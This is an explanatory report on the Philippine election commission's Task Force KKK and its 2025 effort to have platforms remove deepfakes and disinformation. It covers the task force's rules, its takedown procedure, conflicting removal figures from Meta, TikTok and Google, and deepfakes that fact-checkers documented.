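# COMELEC's Task Force KKK and the removal of deepfakes in the 2025 Philippine elections

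## The task force, its rules and how a takedown request worked

Task Force KKK sa Halalan is a unit of the Commission on Elections (COMELEC), the constitutional body that runs Philippine elections. Its job is to counter election disinformation. The initials stand for Katotohanan, Katapatan at Katarungan (truth, honesty and justice). In the 2025 campaign, the task force monitored social media for false and AI-made election content and pursued people who posted it. It could not remove posts itself, so it asked Meta, TikTok and Google to take them down.

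In the midterm election of 12 May 2025, Filipinos elected 12 of the 24 senators, the House of Representatives and more than 18,000 local officials from about 41,000 candidates. According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* (2025), 93 per cent of Filipino internet users had a Facebook account, so any attempt to police the online campaign depended heavily on Facebook's American owner, Meta.

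### Origins

COMELEC first announced a Task Force Kontra Fake News ("against fake news") in April 2022, a month before that year's vote, as Ducusin reported in *Comelec forms TF vs fake news* (2022). George Garcia, then a commissioner and later COMELEC's chairman, said the task force would pursue falsehoods about the commission and leave candidates to defend themselves, according to the Inquirer's *Comelec creates anti-fake news task force*.

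The present unit began as a task force that COMELEC created on 17 July 2023. The commission renamed it a year later and launched it on 18 July 2024 at a forum on AI and elections at the University of the Philippines, so some press reports give July 2024 as the founding date. *Task Force 'KKK sa Halalan' formed vs AI-driven mis/disinformation* (Patinio, 2024) described a broad mandate to monitor television, radio, print and online content, educate voters, and recommend the prosecution of people who spread falsehoods. *Comelec forms task force vs media stunts* (Aning, 2024) noted that the duties also included "prebunking", or correcting a false claim before it spreads. Commissioner Nelson Celis took charge of the task force.

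Garcia used the launch to ask for help in writing rules, because no Philippine law defined AI or deepfakes or punished their misuse. COMELEC issued the rules on 17 September 2024 as *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), better known as Resolution 11064. They took effect on 26 September and made the task force responsible for enforcing them. The director of COMELEC's Education and Information Department chairs the task force, and the director of its Law Department co-chairs it. The other members are lawyers, special investigators, cybersecurity officials and hired experts in digital forensics.

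### What Resolution 11064 covered

COMELEC defined three kinds of manipulated media. A deepfake is an image, video or audio file created with AI to make it falsely appear that an action, statement or event took place. A cheapfake is an authentic image or video placed in a new context to alter its meaning. A softfake involves subtle and often imperceptible changes, such as photo or video edits, that influence opinion without a deepfake's more evident distortions. The resolution bans all three in a single item, but only the definition of a deepfake requires AI, so a takedown request that cites the item does not by itself show that AI was involved.

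Candidates and parties could use AI in campaign material if they disclosed it, explained the nature and extent of the manipulation, and stated that everyone depicted had consented. The disclosure had to appear in the material itself. On an image, its text had to be at least as large as the largest font used and set apart from the rest, for instance in a box. A video needed both a written and a spoken notice, at the beginning and the end, and an audio clip needed a spoken one. COMELEC also required watermarks, metadata or similar technology to record when the content was made and how it was edited. Platforms had to label an item once the task force notified them that it had been manipulated with AI.

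The original rules also required candidates, parties and anyone else who ran a page mainly to promote or defeat a candidate to register it with COMELEC by 13 December 2024. The Makabayan bloc, a group of left-wing lawmakers, objected on free speech and privacy grounds, and on 13 November COMELEC issued an amendment, Resolution 11064-A. It exempted private individuals but still required candidates and parties to register, as Patinio explained in *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*.

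The amendment also narrowed the takedown power. According to Chi (2024), in *Comelec drops social media registration rule for candidates' supporters*, COMELEC could no longer ask platforms to remove posts by private campaigners who broke the campaign rules, though it could still do so for official channels. It is not entirely clear how far this change went, because *COMELEC Social Media Rules*, a guide by the law firm NDV Law, treats the list of prohibited acts as unchanged, and that list applies to "any individual". The most likely reading is that a private supporter no longer had to register but could still face a takedown request over a deepfake.

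By February 2025, only 29 of 66 Senate candidates and 85 of 155 party-list groups had met the registration requirement, as Aning reported in *Comelec eyes shutdown of unregistered socmed campaigners* (2025). Some had tried to register but submitted documents that lacked a notary's stamp or did not match the online copies. COMELEC told the rest that it might ask platforms to remove their pages, so a takedown request could concern a page with nothing false on it.

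The prohibited acts themselves fall into six groups:

- the use of "false amplifiers", such as bots, fake accounts and sham grassroots groups
- coordinated inauthentic behavior, meaning accounts that work together to deceive the public, and the use of hyperactive fake users
- the creation and spread of deepfakes, cheapfakes and softfakes
- the use of fake and unregistered accounts
- the creation and spread of fake news
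- the use of AI content without the required disclosure

None of these acts was an election offense on its own. COMELEC also required that the person's purpose be to spread disinformation or misinformation, either to support or oppose a candidate or party, or against the election system, the commission or the electoral process. The wording is awkward because COMELEC defined misinformation as false information spread with or without intent to mislead, and it is hard to see how someone who shares a falsehood by mistake could have the purpose of spreading misinformation. An act that met the requirement "may constitute" an offense under Section 261(z)(11) of the 1985 Omnibus Election Code.

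That statute also has a purpose test, but a narrower one than the resolution's. It punishes a person who spreads false and alarming reports on matters such as the printing of ballots, a postponement, a change of polling place or the general conduct of the vote, in order to disrupt the election or confuse voters. A fake video announcing that election day has moved is clearly the kind of report it covers. A fake celebrity endorsement satisfies the resolution but is harder to prosecute under the statute, since a prosecutor would have to argue that it concerned the conduct of the election and not merely one candidate. The difference matters because Section 264 of the code punishes violations with one to six years in prison without probation, a permanent ban from public office and loss of the right to vote, according to the Daily Tribune's *Comelec warns vs fake posts claiming barangay polls are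 postponed* (2026).

### From detection to takedown request

Article V, Section 2 of the resolution sets out what the task force had to do once it detected a prohibited act or received a report of one:

1. Gather, record and preserve the evidence.
2. Validate the report and carry out an initial investigation.
3. Issue a show-cause order, which tells the alleged offender to explain why they should not face a complaint.
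4. File an election offense complaint, on its own initiative, with COMELEC's Law Department.
5. Ask the platform or internet provider to take down the content and the account behind it, or bring the same demand to a government body such as the National Telecommunications Commission or the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC).
6. Refer the case to other agencies if the post may have broken another law, such as the Cybercrime Prevention Act, or if the platform refused to comply.
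7. Publicly debunk fake news about the election system, COMELEC or the electoral process.

The task force was to do all this "immediately", but COMELEC set no deadline for any step. It also did not say that a takedown request had to wait for the poster's reply to a show-cause order, so a platform could receive the request first.

A request to a platform had to include at least the provision that the post violated, the exact web address of the content, the name and signature of the COMELEC official making the request, and any other facts needed to justify removal. It had no field for whether AI had made the item, which mattered later when officials counted removals.

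An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a candidate for governor posts a one-minute video on the campaign's registered Facebook page. A cloned voice of a well-known singer urges people to vote for the candidate. The singer never recorded the message, and nothing in the video mentions AI. (Garcia had warned of much this situation in October 2024.)

An analyst would save the video and its web address, then check the voice, perhaps with detection software and a call to the singer's management. The task force would order the candidate and the campaign's social media manager to explain themselves, and would file a complaint with the Law Department. It would also send Meta a request, signed by an official, that cited the disclosure rule and the ban on deepfakes, gave the video's address and set out the facts, including the singer's denial. Meta's reviewers would then decide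 whether to remove the video. If they declined, the task force could refer the matter to another agency, but its own procedure would offer nothing further. It would have no duty to debunk the video, because the last step covers falsehoods about the election and the commission, not about candidates.

The case would be harder if a fan had made the video and posted it on a personal page. After the November amendment, the task force would probably have had to rely on the deepfake ban alone and show that the fan meant to spread disinformation.

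### What the platforms promised, and what the law allowed

Representatives of Meta, Google and TikTok signed a pledge of support on 21 October 2024. ABS-CBN's *Social media platforms vow to support Comelec fight vs disinformation* lists the pledge's 11 commitments in full. They are general and include opening communication channels for election authorities, establishing a strategy against misinformation about electoral participation, publishing information about paid political content and continuing to coordinate after the vote. None of the commitments requires a company to remove a post at COMELEC's request, sets a response time or mentions AI.

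Garcia described the arrangement in stronger terms the next day. He said the companies had agreed to take down violent and false posts and to act at once against the accounts of unregistered candidates, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Comelec coordinates with social media platforms to reduce misinformation for 2025 polls* (2024). That assurance is not among the 11 commitments, though the companies may have given it separately. In the same remarks, Garcia said COMELEC would not act directly against posts, since that might violate free speech, and that people should take complaints to the platforms.

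On 28 February 2025, a wider group of law enforcement agencies, civil society organizations and accredited citizens' arms (volunteer groups that COMELEC recognizes as election watchdogs) signed a pledge of commitment. Some partners did mainly educational work. The law institute at the University of the Philippines, which had helped COMELEC consult on the rules, promised information campaigns that "respect free speech", according to the UP Law Center's *Pledge to Combat Misinformation and Disinformation in the 2025 Elections* (2025).

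By then the task force had brought its first case, accusing a candidate for vice mayor in Isabela province of posting Facebook videos that claimed to show how to rig the vote by hacking the counting machines, as the Inquirer's *Misinformation, disinformation can make or break 2025 polls* (2025) reported. It filed the charge under the Cybercrime Prevention Act, although a claim about hacked counting machines is close to what Section 261(z)(11) describes.

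COMELEC's authority over the platforms rested on its own interpretation of the law. The Fair Elections Act lets the commission regulate election propaganda on television and radio, in newspapers and in "any other medium", and COMELEC classed social media as a form of mass media in its rules. Garcia said the commission had "decided to interpret" its power over media to include social media, and he invited critics to test the point in the Supreme Court, according to ABS-CBN's *Comelec defends social media regulation for 2025 elections* (2024). He also conceded that regulation would be easy only if the platforms cooperated.

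No statute compelled a platform to remove a post because COMELEC asked. A month before the registration deadline, Garcia acknowledged that there was still no law regulating social media (Cabalza, *Comelec justifies regulation of poll materials online*, 2024). If a platform refused a request, the resolution provided for referral to another agency "for appropriate action" but set no penalty for the company. In September 2025, Garcia told a House committee that COMELEC, a constitutional body, was still pleading with private firms. He said their reviewers, often in the United States, applied their own standards and frequently denied requests (Rasing, *COMELEC Chairman Garcia laments lack of social media regulation in the PH*, 2025). Official removal figures give a different impression of how often the companies complied.

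Other parts of the government had no more leverage. Jay Ruiz, the presidential communications secretary, told lawmakers that Meta had refused to remove a fake memo bearing the name of the Executive Secretary's office, even with a certification from the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT). This is the government's own account, from the Presidential Communications Office's *PCO Chief Ruiz stresses Meta's duty to stop fake news*.

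### The Threat Monitoring Center

In the last week of the campaign, COMELEC, DICT and the CICC opened a round-the-clock Threat Monitoring Center in Quezon City. Sources differ on the opening date because DICT announced it as running on 5 May (Fuentes, 2025, *'Digital war room' vs fake news now up and running*), but officials held a formal opening on 9 May, three days before the vote. A DICT official told Newsbytes.PH that officials had put the center together in two days (*Comelec, CICC launch 'war room' against poll threats*, 2025).

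Six agencies supplied staff: COMELEC, DICT, the CICC, the police Anti-Cybercrime Group, the National Bureau of Investigation and the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency. ABS-CBN's *Halalan Threat Monitoring Center to fight 'fake news'* (2025) adds that election watchdogs and the platforms supported the work. COMELEC assigned about 30 people, according to Jaymalin in the *Philippine Star*. The public could report suspicious posts to a hotline, 1326. In Malaya's *Meta steps up take down of election-related fake news* (2025), DICT described a three-level system in which analysts monitored the reports, with supervisors and investigators above them.

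The staff also used a commercial social listening platform, which tracks posts across social networks, to find viral falsehoods, gauge public sentiment and spot threats to the election. Arizona State University's *Country Profile* (2026), which the intergovernmental organization International IDEA prepared with election bodies, does not name the product. The profile credits the collaboration with "significantly reducing the spread of harmful narratives", but it draws mainly on interviews with election staff and offers no measurement, so the claim is best read as COMELEC's view of its own work.

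At the formal opening, officials said the center would address reports of vote-buying within an hour and detect AI-generated content within minutes. For disinformation, staff would flag the post and send the platform a takedown request. *24/7 threat monitoring center launched vs. online disinformation* (Dela Cruz, 2025) gives these times but not the name of the detection software or its error rate, which matters because a false alarm could lead to a request to remove genuine footage. The times were targets for the center's own work, and how long removal took still depended on the companies. A Google representative said at the opening that some posts were easy to take down while others needed more time to verify. Ruiz used the word *pakiusap*, a plea, when he asked the platforms to comply when the government identified a post as fake.

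ABS-CBN reported that the center would run for a month, but the Presidential Communications Office's *PBBM directs DICT to monitor threats to May 12 elections* (2025) said two days. By mid-June the government had dismantled it, and a newly appointed CICC official was promising to rebuild it, according to ABS-CBN's *New cybercrime body official to rebuild threat monitoring center*. The task force continued, and in June 2026 it was monitoring social media ahead of that year's village and youth elections.

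## How many posts were removed, and who counted them

The fullest count of COMELEC's takedown requests covers only one company, Meta. According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025), the commission sent Meta 1,326 requests to remove content during the campaign, and Meta approved 94 per cent of them within 24 hours. It did not approve the other 80 or so in that time. COMELEC averaged roughly 15 requests a day over the Senate campaign, which began on 11 February and lasted about three months.

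Meta may have rejected some of the 80 or so remaining requests and approved others on the second day or later, but the mission gave no breakdown. It also did not explain whether "approved" meant that Meta had deleted a post everywhere, hidden it only from users in the Philippines, or just accepted the request for review. The number of posts is also uncertain, because a single request could concern a whole page or account.

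The mission did not count requests about AI content separately. Some requests may have concerned cloned voices, and others ordinary falsehoods, such as the claim that people without a national ID could not vote. A few may have concerned unregistered campaign pages with nothing false on them. If the count is complete, COMELEC sent Meta at most 1,326 requests about deepfakes during the campaign, and possibly far fewer.

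It is also unclear who supplied the figures. The EU Election Observation Mission cited no source for them, and its analysts arrived on 28 March, more than six weeks into the campaign, so they could not have tallied every request themselves. Its *Preliminary Statement* (2025), issued two days after the vote, mentioned a direct channel between Meta and COMELEC but gave no request count in its discussion of social media. The mission met both election officials and platform representatives. Either side could have provided the number later, and both had reason to show that the partnership worked.

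Press coverage does not provide a second count. Chi (2025), in *Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls*, and the Inquirer's *Poll observers from EU note socmed misuse, ‘outdated’ laws* (2025) both repeat the mission's figures. The mission's social media analyst, Lukasz Widla-Domaradzki, told Chi that platforms usually removed disinformation within 24 hours, but this claim also comes from the mission.

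The CICC's hotline for suspicious posts was also 1326, as the Manila Bulletin's *24/7 disinformation war room launched ahead of midterm polls* (2025) confirms. The match may be a coincidence, and no conclusion follows from it without an independent count of the requests.

### What the platforms removed under their own rules

TikTok published more detail than Meta. Mateo (2025) reported in *Over 1.1 M TikTok accounts blocked during polls* that the platform removed more than 573,000 fake accounts between 24 March and 12 May and blocked another 550,000 spam accounts created in the Philippines.

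In April, TikTok also took down three "covert influence networks", groups of fake accounts that promoted some politicians and attacked others. The South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections* gives their sizes. One had 124 accounts, which posted the same material repeatedly, and more than 10,000 followers. Another had 36 accounts posing as invented people and nearly 19,000 followers. The third had 29 accounts with the Philippine flag as their profile picture and just over 3,000 followers. These are probably the three "troll farms" that the EU observers said TikTok had removed. Their 189 accounts were a tiny share of the million or more that TikTok removed or blocked.

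The EU observers reported that TikTok removed 4,100 posts between 7 and 12 May for violating its policies. According to the South China Morning Post, TikTok itself reported removing over 4,000 under its rules on election integrity, misinformation and AI-generated images. This is the only removal figure from the campaign reported with any mention of AI, but TikTok combined the categories, so AI-made posts could have been a handful of the total or most of it.

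The 4,100 posts were also few compared with TikTok's ordinary removals. The company removed 4.85 million Philippine videos for all kinds of violations in the last three months of 2024, according to *TikTok: Actions Taken vs 'Harmful' Misinformation* (Clapano, 2025). That is about 53,000 a day, compared with fewer than 700 a day for election-related content in the final week of the campaign.

Meta's representative, Genixon David, told DICT on 2 May that the company had removed "thousands" of fake pages and accounts, some of them foreign, for spreading disinformation or for coordinated inauthentic behavior. The figure comes from a DICT statement, which the Inquirer reported in *Meta takes down ‘thousands’ of fake accounts, pages* (2025). Meta gave no exact number, and the statement did not say over what period it had removed the accounts or how many posts they had published.

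The task force cannot take credit for these totals, because the companies enforced their own rules and relied mostly on their own detection. A TikTok spokesperson told the *Philippine Star* that the company removes 98 per cent of harmful misinformation "proactively", which presumably means before anyone reports it. If the same rate applied to the 4,100 posts, reports from all outsiders, including ordinary users and fact-checkers, would have led to only about 80 removals. This estimate is rough at best, because the 4,100 posts included more than misinformation.

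Government reports may still have prompted some of the platforms' actions. TikTok said it investigates leads from partners in the Philippines, according to Vera Files' *À la carte influence operations*, and the EU observers noted that DICT had reported several suspected coordinated campaigns to Meta. Neither company said how many removals began this way. Adding the platforms' totals to COMELEC's requests could count some content twice, because a post that COMELEC flagged could also break a platform's rules.

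### Google and the transparency reports

There is no known count of COMELEC's requests to Google, which owns YouTube. According to the Manila Bulletin's *Tech for democracy* (2025), Google trained the commission to use its reporting tools for government partners so that COMELEC could refer videos to YouTube for review under its policies.

The nearest available figure comes from a House hearing reported in the Inquirer's *Google: PH 8th country with most deleted YouTube vids*. A Google representative said YouTube had deleted 181,841 Philippine videos in one reporting period. AI detection accounted for 97 per cent of the removals, reports from regular users for 2 per cent, and reports from organizations and government agencies for 1 per cent. That 1 per cent is about 1,800 videos, but it combines reports from private groups and state agencies and is not limited to elections.

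Google and TikTok both publish government removal requests by country. For the first half of 2025, Google reported 279 requests from Bangladesh and explained why it had not acted on a group of 166 YouTube addresses, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025*. TikTok publishes its figures every six months in the dataset *TikTok Government & Legal Requests*. The same totals for the Philippines would probably include requests from other agencies on other subjects, so they would not show how many came from the task force.

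Meta's country reports are even less likely to help, because they cover content that Meta restricts under local law. When a government flags a post, Meta first checks it against the Community Standards, its own worldwide rules, and removes it if it breaks them, "regardless of the source of the report". If Meta approved most of COMELEC's requests under the Community Standards, it probably included those removals in its general enforcement figures, with nothing to connect them to the commission.

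The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had recommended that the company publish how many government requests it receives on Community Standards grounds. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta said it considered the recommendation implemented. It cited its reports for the European Union and Türkiye but mentioned none for the Philippines.

The distinction can also matter to the person who posted the content. According to Meta's *Content restrictions*, when the company restricts a post because of a legal request from a government or court, it usually tells the user which authority asked. The page doesn't say that Meta does the same for posts it removes under its own rules, so a Filipino user might never learn that COMELEC had flagged their post.

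### What officials said about response times

Philippine officials described Meta as slower and less cooperative than the EU observers did. DICT and the CICC met the company on 2 May, ten days before the vote, to ask for faster removals. ABS-CBN's *Make fake news takedowns faster, Meta told by DICT and cybercrime watchdog* reports that DICT Secretary Henry Aguda called slow responses unacceptable during an election. He also asked for more local moderation, arguing that reviewers who missed Filipino humor, sarcasm or regional dialects could remove legitimate posts and leave harmful ones up.

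DICT said at the time that the major platforms had adopted procedures to review and take down false content within 24 to 48 hours. If the EU observers' figure is right, Meta met the 24-hour limit for nearly all of COMELEC's requests.

On election day, DICT said its pressure had led Meta to remove posts faster, some within an hour, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT says its pressure on Meta led to faster takedowns* (2025). The one-hour figure described the quickest cases, and DICT gave no average. The department did not identify the posts, and the only confirmation came from the CICC, its own attached agency. Casucian (2025), in *DICT reports faster takedown of election disinformation on Meta platforms*, and Malaya both drew on the same DICT statement.

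Soon after this praise, on 4 June, Aguda again urged Meta to apply its Community Standards strictly in the Philippines, as Aguda said it did in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and to block fake news within the country (Ronda, 2025, *DICT to Meta: Act vs fake news, disinformation*).

Garcia told the House appropriations committee on 1 September 2025 that the platforms usually denied COMELEC's requests, which conflicts directly with the 94 per cent figure. He also complained of delay. Rasing reported that he wanted to ask the companies what COMELEC had to show them to get a post removed without weeks or months of difficulty.

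The gap is too large for rounding to explain. If Meta had denied most of the 1,326 requests, it would have denied at least 664. Based on the EU observers' figures, it could have denied about 86 at most, even if it eventually rejected every request it did not approve within a day.

### Can both accounts be right?

No source reconciles the two accounts, so any explanation is an inference. Garcia and the EU observers may have been describing different requests. Garcia gave no figures or dates, and it is unclear which companies he meant, because Rasing's article describes TikTok as a Meta platform. He may have included requests to TikTok or Google, or requests made after the election. He may also have been thinking of the difficult cases, which are the most likely to reach a chairman, and eighty late or unsuccessful requests in three months, nearly one a day, would be enough to leave a strong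 impression.

Some of the difference could also come from the meaning of "approved". If Meta counted a request as approved once it accepted it for review, it could have approved 94 per cent of requests within a day and still taken weeks to decide on some posts, or left them up.

Separate reporting channels offer a good explanation for DICT's complaints, but not for Garcia's, which were about COMELEC's requests. The Global Filipino Magazine's *Meta tells Philippine gov’t it has 40,000 people and $30B fighting misinformation* quotes Meta as saying that more government agencies had direct access to its reporting channel in the Philippines than in any other country, and that DICT and the Presidential Communications Office had dedicated channels. The delays that annoyed DICT in May may therefore have involved requests outside COMELEC's total.

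Meta says that if a flagged post does not break its Community Standards, it sends the post to a legal review, which considers whether the request is procedurally valid and whether the post is illegal under local law. That extra step could take much longer. COMELEC would also have had a weaker case in a legal review because it had no statute on social media to rely on.

A late improvement by Meta is a weaker explanation. The 94 per cent covers the whole campaign, so slow responses before May could have affected only a small share of requests, unless COMELEC sent most of them in the last few days, which is possible because the Threat Monitoring Center opened in the final week. But faster removals in May would not explain why Garcia was still complaining in September.

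Garcia was speaking at a budget hearing and lamenting the lack of a law on social media, so he had a reason to stress the refusals. His remark is a first-hand account, though an imprecise one. The EU observers give a precise figure without stating its source.

The most likely explanation is that Meta quickly approved routine requests about posts that broke its own rules, and that Garcia was describing disputes over posts that broke only COMELEC's rules. If so, the 94 per cent figure may not reflect how Meta handled deepfakes. Meta says it removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. A fake celebrity endorsement would not normally meet that test, though Meta could still remove it for another reason, such as being posted from a fake account.

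Bernama's *Meta Commits To Faster Takedowns, Data Sharing On Child Abuse Cases* reports that, in later talks with the Philippine government, Meta agreed to work with DICT, the CICC and other agencies on recommendations for identifying AI-generated content that it should remove immediately. This suggests that the two sides had no agreed process for removing deepfakes quickly before then.

### The report promised to Congress

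The task force may already have records showing how many posts were removed. At the September hearing, Representative Antonino Roman asked Garcia for a transparency report on content that platforms had removed at COMELEC's request. According to Rasing, Garcia replied that the commission was preparing one for Congress and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and that the task force had collated what the platforms had and had not taken down.

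It is unclear whether COMELEC delivered the report or whether anyone published it. A full list of requests, with the date and outcome of each, would show how often each company refused and how long it took to respond. The list might not show how many of the posts were deepfakes, because takedown requests did not have to mention AI.

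## The deepfakes that fact-checkers and candidates reported

Fact-checkers described several deepfakes in detail, whereas the removal totals do not identify any individually. Most of the fact-checkers' reports appeared through Tsek.ph, a coalition of Philippine fact-checking organizations. *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025), written by two members of the coalition's staff, reviews the altered images, video and audio that its partners examined between 11 February and 10 May 2025. It counts 35 distinct claims, of which 11 were likely deepfakes and 24 were cheapfakes. Ten of the 11 deepfakes had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video, so at least eight had both.

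These numbers do not measure how common deepfakes were or how many people saw them, because fact-checkers choose what to examine. The CICC said in March 2025 that it was detecting 200 to 300 deepfakes a day, according to *Deepfakes, cyber attacks seen to rise as 2025 elections approaches* (2025). That figure does not measure election deepfakes either, because it could include repeated copies and material unrelated to the vote.

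The word "likely" also matters because fact-checkers often proved that a clip was fake by finding the original footage, which shows that someone altered the footage but not that they used AI.

### Fakes about candidates

Several of the clips grew out of the feud between President Marcos and the family of former president Rodrigo Duterte. On 27 April, First Lady Liza Marcos posted a photo of herself in Rome, where the couple had attended Pope Francis's funeral. A YouTube channel turned the photo into a video of her dancing and uploaded it the next day with the tags "#ai" and "#funny".

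Tsek.ph's *AI-manipulated Liza Marcos video misused to promote Duterte candidates* explains that on 1 May, a TikTok user combined the dance with a clip of a congressman and text urging people to vote for Duterte's ten Senate candidates and two others. Gonzales and Chua interpreted the post as a false endorsement by the First Lady, but it could also have been meant to mock a political rival. The YouTube version had 59,561 views, but there is no figure for the TikTok version, which contained the appeal for votes.

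The evidence that AI was used is stronger for a Facebook video, posted on 19 April, that endorsed Apollo Quiboloy, a detained religious leader whom Duterte backed for the Senate. The speaker was "Mat outdoors", a ready-made avatar in the video program Pippit, which matches an avatar's lip movements to any script. The avatar also made false claims about Quiboloy's church and the Roman Catholic Church. Tsek.ph's *AI-generated foreigner in FB reel endorses Quiboloy* found no AI disclosure on the post, which had 1,900 shares.

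Since the avatar did not impersonate anyone, it probably violated COMELEC's disclosure requirement more clearly than the ban on deepfakes. But if the page belonged to a private supporter, the November 2024 amendment may have stopped the commission from requesting removal over the missing disclosure. Invented speakers continued to appear after the vote. In June, allies of Vice President Sara Duterte, the former president's daughter, shared a video of two AI-generated schoolboys criticizing her impeachment trial, Fortune (2025) reported.

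Some AI campaign material was not deceptive in this way. A Facebook page made an advertisement for Ang Probinsyano, one of the party-list groups that compete for reserved seats in the House. The page's administrator told FactRakers, a student fact-checking project at the University of the Philippines, that AI had produced the video and nobody in it was real. The post had Facebook's AI label but not the full notices COMELEC required. Tsek.ph rated the advertisement "needs context" instead of "altered", so it probably isn't included in the count of 11. The task force could still have pursued the missing notices.

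### Fakes about Duterte's arrest

Philippine authorities arrested Rodrigo Duterte on 11 March and surrendered him to the International Criminal Court over killings in his war on drugs. Within a week, a three-minute clip on the Chinese network Weibo appeared to show Sara Duterte defending her father in fluent Mandarin. She had spoken in English at a press briefing in The Hague that an Indian news channel streamed on 16 March.

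The clip drew tens of thousands of views on Weibo and hundreds of shares on TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, according to the AFP fact-check in Tsek.ph's *Clip of Sara Duterte speaking up on father's arrest in fluent Mandarin*. The clip presented Duterte as an "anti-drug hero" to a largely Chinese-speaking audience. It was only weakly connected to the election because Sara Duterte was not a candidate. COMELEC had no known arrangement with Weibo or Douyin.

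On the opposite side, a video appeared to show the American basketball player LeBron James calling Duterte the "Massacre King" and demanding his conviction. Villanueva (2025), in *Fact check*, found that the creator had joined footage from three old interviews, matched the mouth movements to a new script and imitated James's voice. The Instagram account had already published three similar videos, including one on "semifeudalism in the Philippines", and its name, "kalebronjames", also suggested that the video was satire.

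Some viewers recognized the joke, while others had questioned whether an earlier video was AI-generated. The post had 1,393 shares and was still online on 21 March, three days after it appeared. Duterte was running for mayor of Davao City, so the video attacked a candidate, but it was about his trial rather than the mayoral race. The task force would also have struggled to prove an intent to spread disinformation, because viewers could recognize the account as satire.

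### Scams with famous faces

Gonzales and Chua also listed a video of an invented feud between Elon Musk and President Marcos among the politically motivated deepfakes. Musk appears to complain that the Philippine government was hiding his cryptocurrency platform. Some of the footage came from an ANC newscast of 19 February, in which the anchor mentioned neither Musk nor cryptocurrency. The rest came from an interview with Musk that PressONE.PH's *Mga deepfake na video ginamit laban kina Elon Musk at Marcos Jr* traced.

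The video's political label is doubtful. In it, a fake Musk promised viewers millions of pesos a month for a deposit of 15,000 pesos, and a fake Marcos then promoted the same platform that he was supposedly suppressing. A propagandist would have little reason to include that contradiction, but it makes sense if the aim was to collect deposits. Tsek.ph's *Deepfaked videos pit Elon Musk vs Marcos Jr* called the video a potential scam and compared it to one from December 2024.

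Other deepfakes used the faces and voices of the newsreaders Noli de Castro and Vicky Morales, the health advocate Willie Ong and the businessman Ramon Ang to promote investments or dubious products. Gonzales and Chua argued that such fakes can also make viewers doubt real news, which is plausible but not tested by their count.

They did not say how many of the 11 deepfakes were scams. They described seven political clips individually, including two that linked left-wing candidates to communist rebels, which leaves about four scams and product promotions. Counting the Musk video as a scam and excluding the two clips about Duterte's arrest leaves only about four deepfakes directly about election candidates among the 35 altered claims.

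The platforms could have removed a fraudulent investment video under their own rules, and other agencies could ask them to. In June 2025, the CICC asked platforms to take down another video in which Marcos appeared to endorse a Musk investment scheme, according to PhilSTAR Life. That request came after the election and did not involve Task Force KKK.

### The Vice Ganda edits

The most common fakes did not require AI. On 3 May, the comedian and television host Vice Ganda posted an 11-second video endorsing Benhur Abalos for the Senate. The endorsement appeared as text over the video, so anyone with basic editing software could change it. Tsek.ph's *Altered reel misrepresents Vice Ganda's Senate endorsement* showed that a Facebook page replaced Abalos with 12 other candidates a day later.

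Another page used the same video to warn voters against a "crocodile", a common Filipino insult for a corrupt politician, and added a picture of Lordan Suan, a congressman seeking reelection in Cagayan de Oro. The post had 342,000 views and 1,100 shares, according to VERA Files' *Clip of Vice Ganda warning against reelecting Cagayan de Oro lawmaker* (2025). Some commenters believed the warning was real, while others replied with the original clip.

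That is far more views than the dancing First Lady video received on YouTube, but fewer shares than the Quiboloy avatar. The comparison is too limited to show that either technique spread better, though it does show that a false endorsement could reach a large audience without a cloned voice or face.

Gonzales and Chua found that 14 of the 24 cheapfakes directly targeted campaigns. Of the 24, eight were about Sara Duterte's impeachment, three about her father's arrest, three about the rift between the two families, and four about news organizations. Some must belong to more than one group, since the counts add up to more than 24.

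There is no known record of the task force asking a platform to remove any of the deepfakes or cheapfakes described so far, or of a platform removing one. The task force may still have acted on them, since COMELEC is not known to have published a list of its requests.

### France Castro's request to COMELEC

More is known about a complaint from France Castro, a House member for the ACT Teachers party-list who was running for the Senate with the Makabayan coalition. Opponents have long accused the coalition of serving the New People's Army (NPA), the armed wing of the Communist Party of the Philippines. Publicly labelling people as communist rebels or their supporters, known as red-tagging, is often followed by harassment or violence, according to DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026).

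On 6 March 2025, a Facebook page using the name "Makabayan" but not belonging to the coalition posted an AI-generated video linking Castro to the NPA. Malaya's *Comelec aid sought vs FB page red-tagging Makabayan bets* (2025) reported that AI content on the page showed her with armed rebels. The coalition complained to Meta without result.

Castro wrote to Garcia on 11 March and enclosed a screen recording. She said that the video was still online and that the page had published at least three more posts the day before. GMA News' *Castro asks Comelec, DICT to take down deepfake videos* (2025) lists what she wanted COMELEC to do:

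- ask Meta to remove the video and disable the page
- ask Meta to act against similar accounts, on the ground that they violated election law as well as Facebook's rules
- investigate the accounts with the police, DICT and the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI)

She also called for wider monitoring, watermarking and removal of deepfakes and cheapfakes during the election period.

On the day of the letter, a different page, Gabay, posted a deepfake in which Castro and five other Makabayan politicians danced, leapt and boxed under a label calling them NPA recruiters. Tsek.ph's *AI-aided red-tagging on the rise* documented how Gabay and a related page, Katunayan TV, mixed AI with older methods. One doctored photo showed supporters of the Kabataan party-list holding signs that declared support for terrorists. Gabay had published 44 short Facebook videos by 14 April, so it evidently remained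 active for at least a month after Castro's complaint.

Garcia replied that COMELEC was "very much willing to assist", as the Daily Tribune's *Comelec to assist candidate vs. red-tagging* (2025) also reported. Two weeks later, Makabayan representatives delivered another letter about red-tagging and harassment, according to *Makabayan seeks Comelec, NBI probe on red-tagging, harassment* (2025). On 26 March, Garcia said he had sent the coalition's complaints to the committee that enforced Resolution 11116, COMELEC's rules against discrimination in the campaign. Those rules made it an election offense to label candidates as members of terrorist groups without established evidence. Castro had cited the rules in her letter, which may explain why the complaint went to that committee instead of Task Force KKK.

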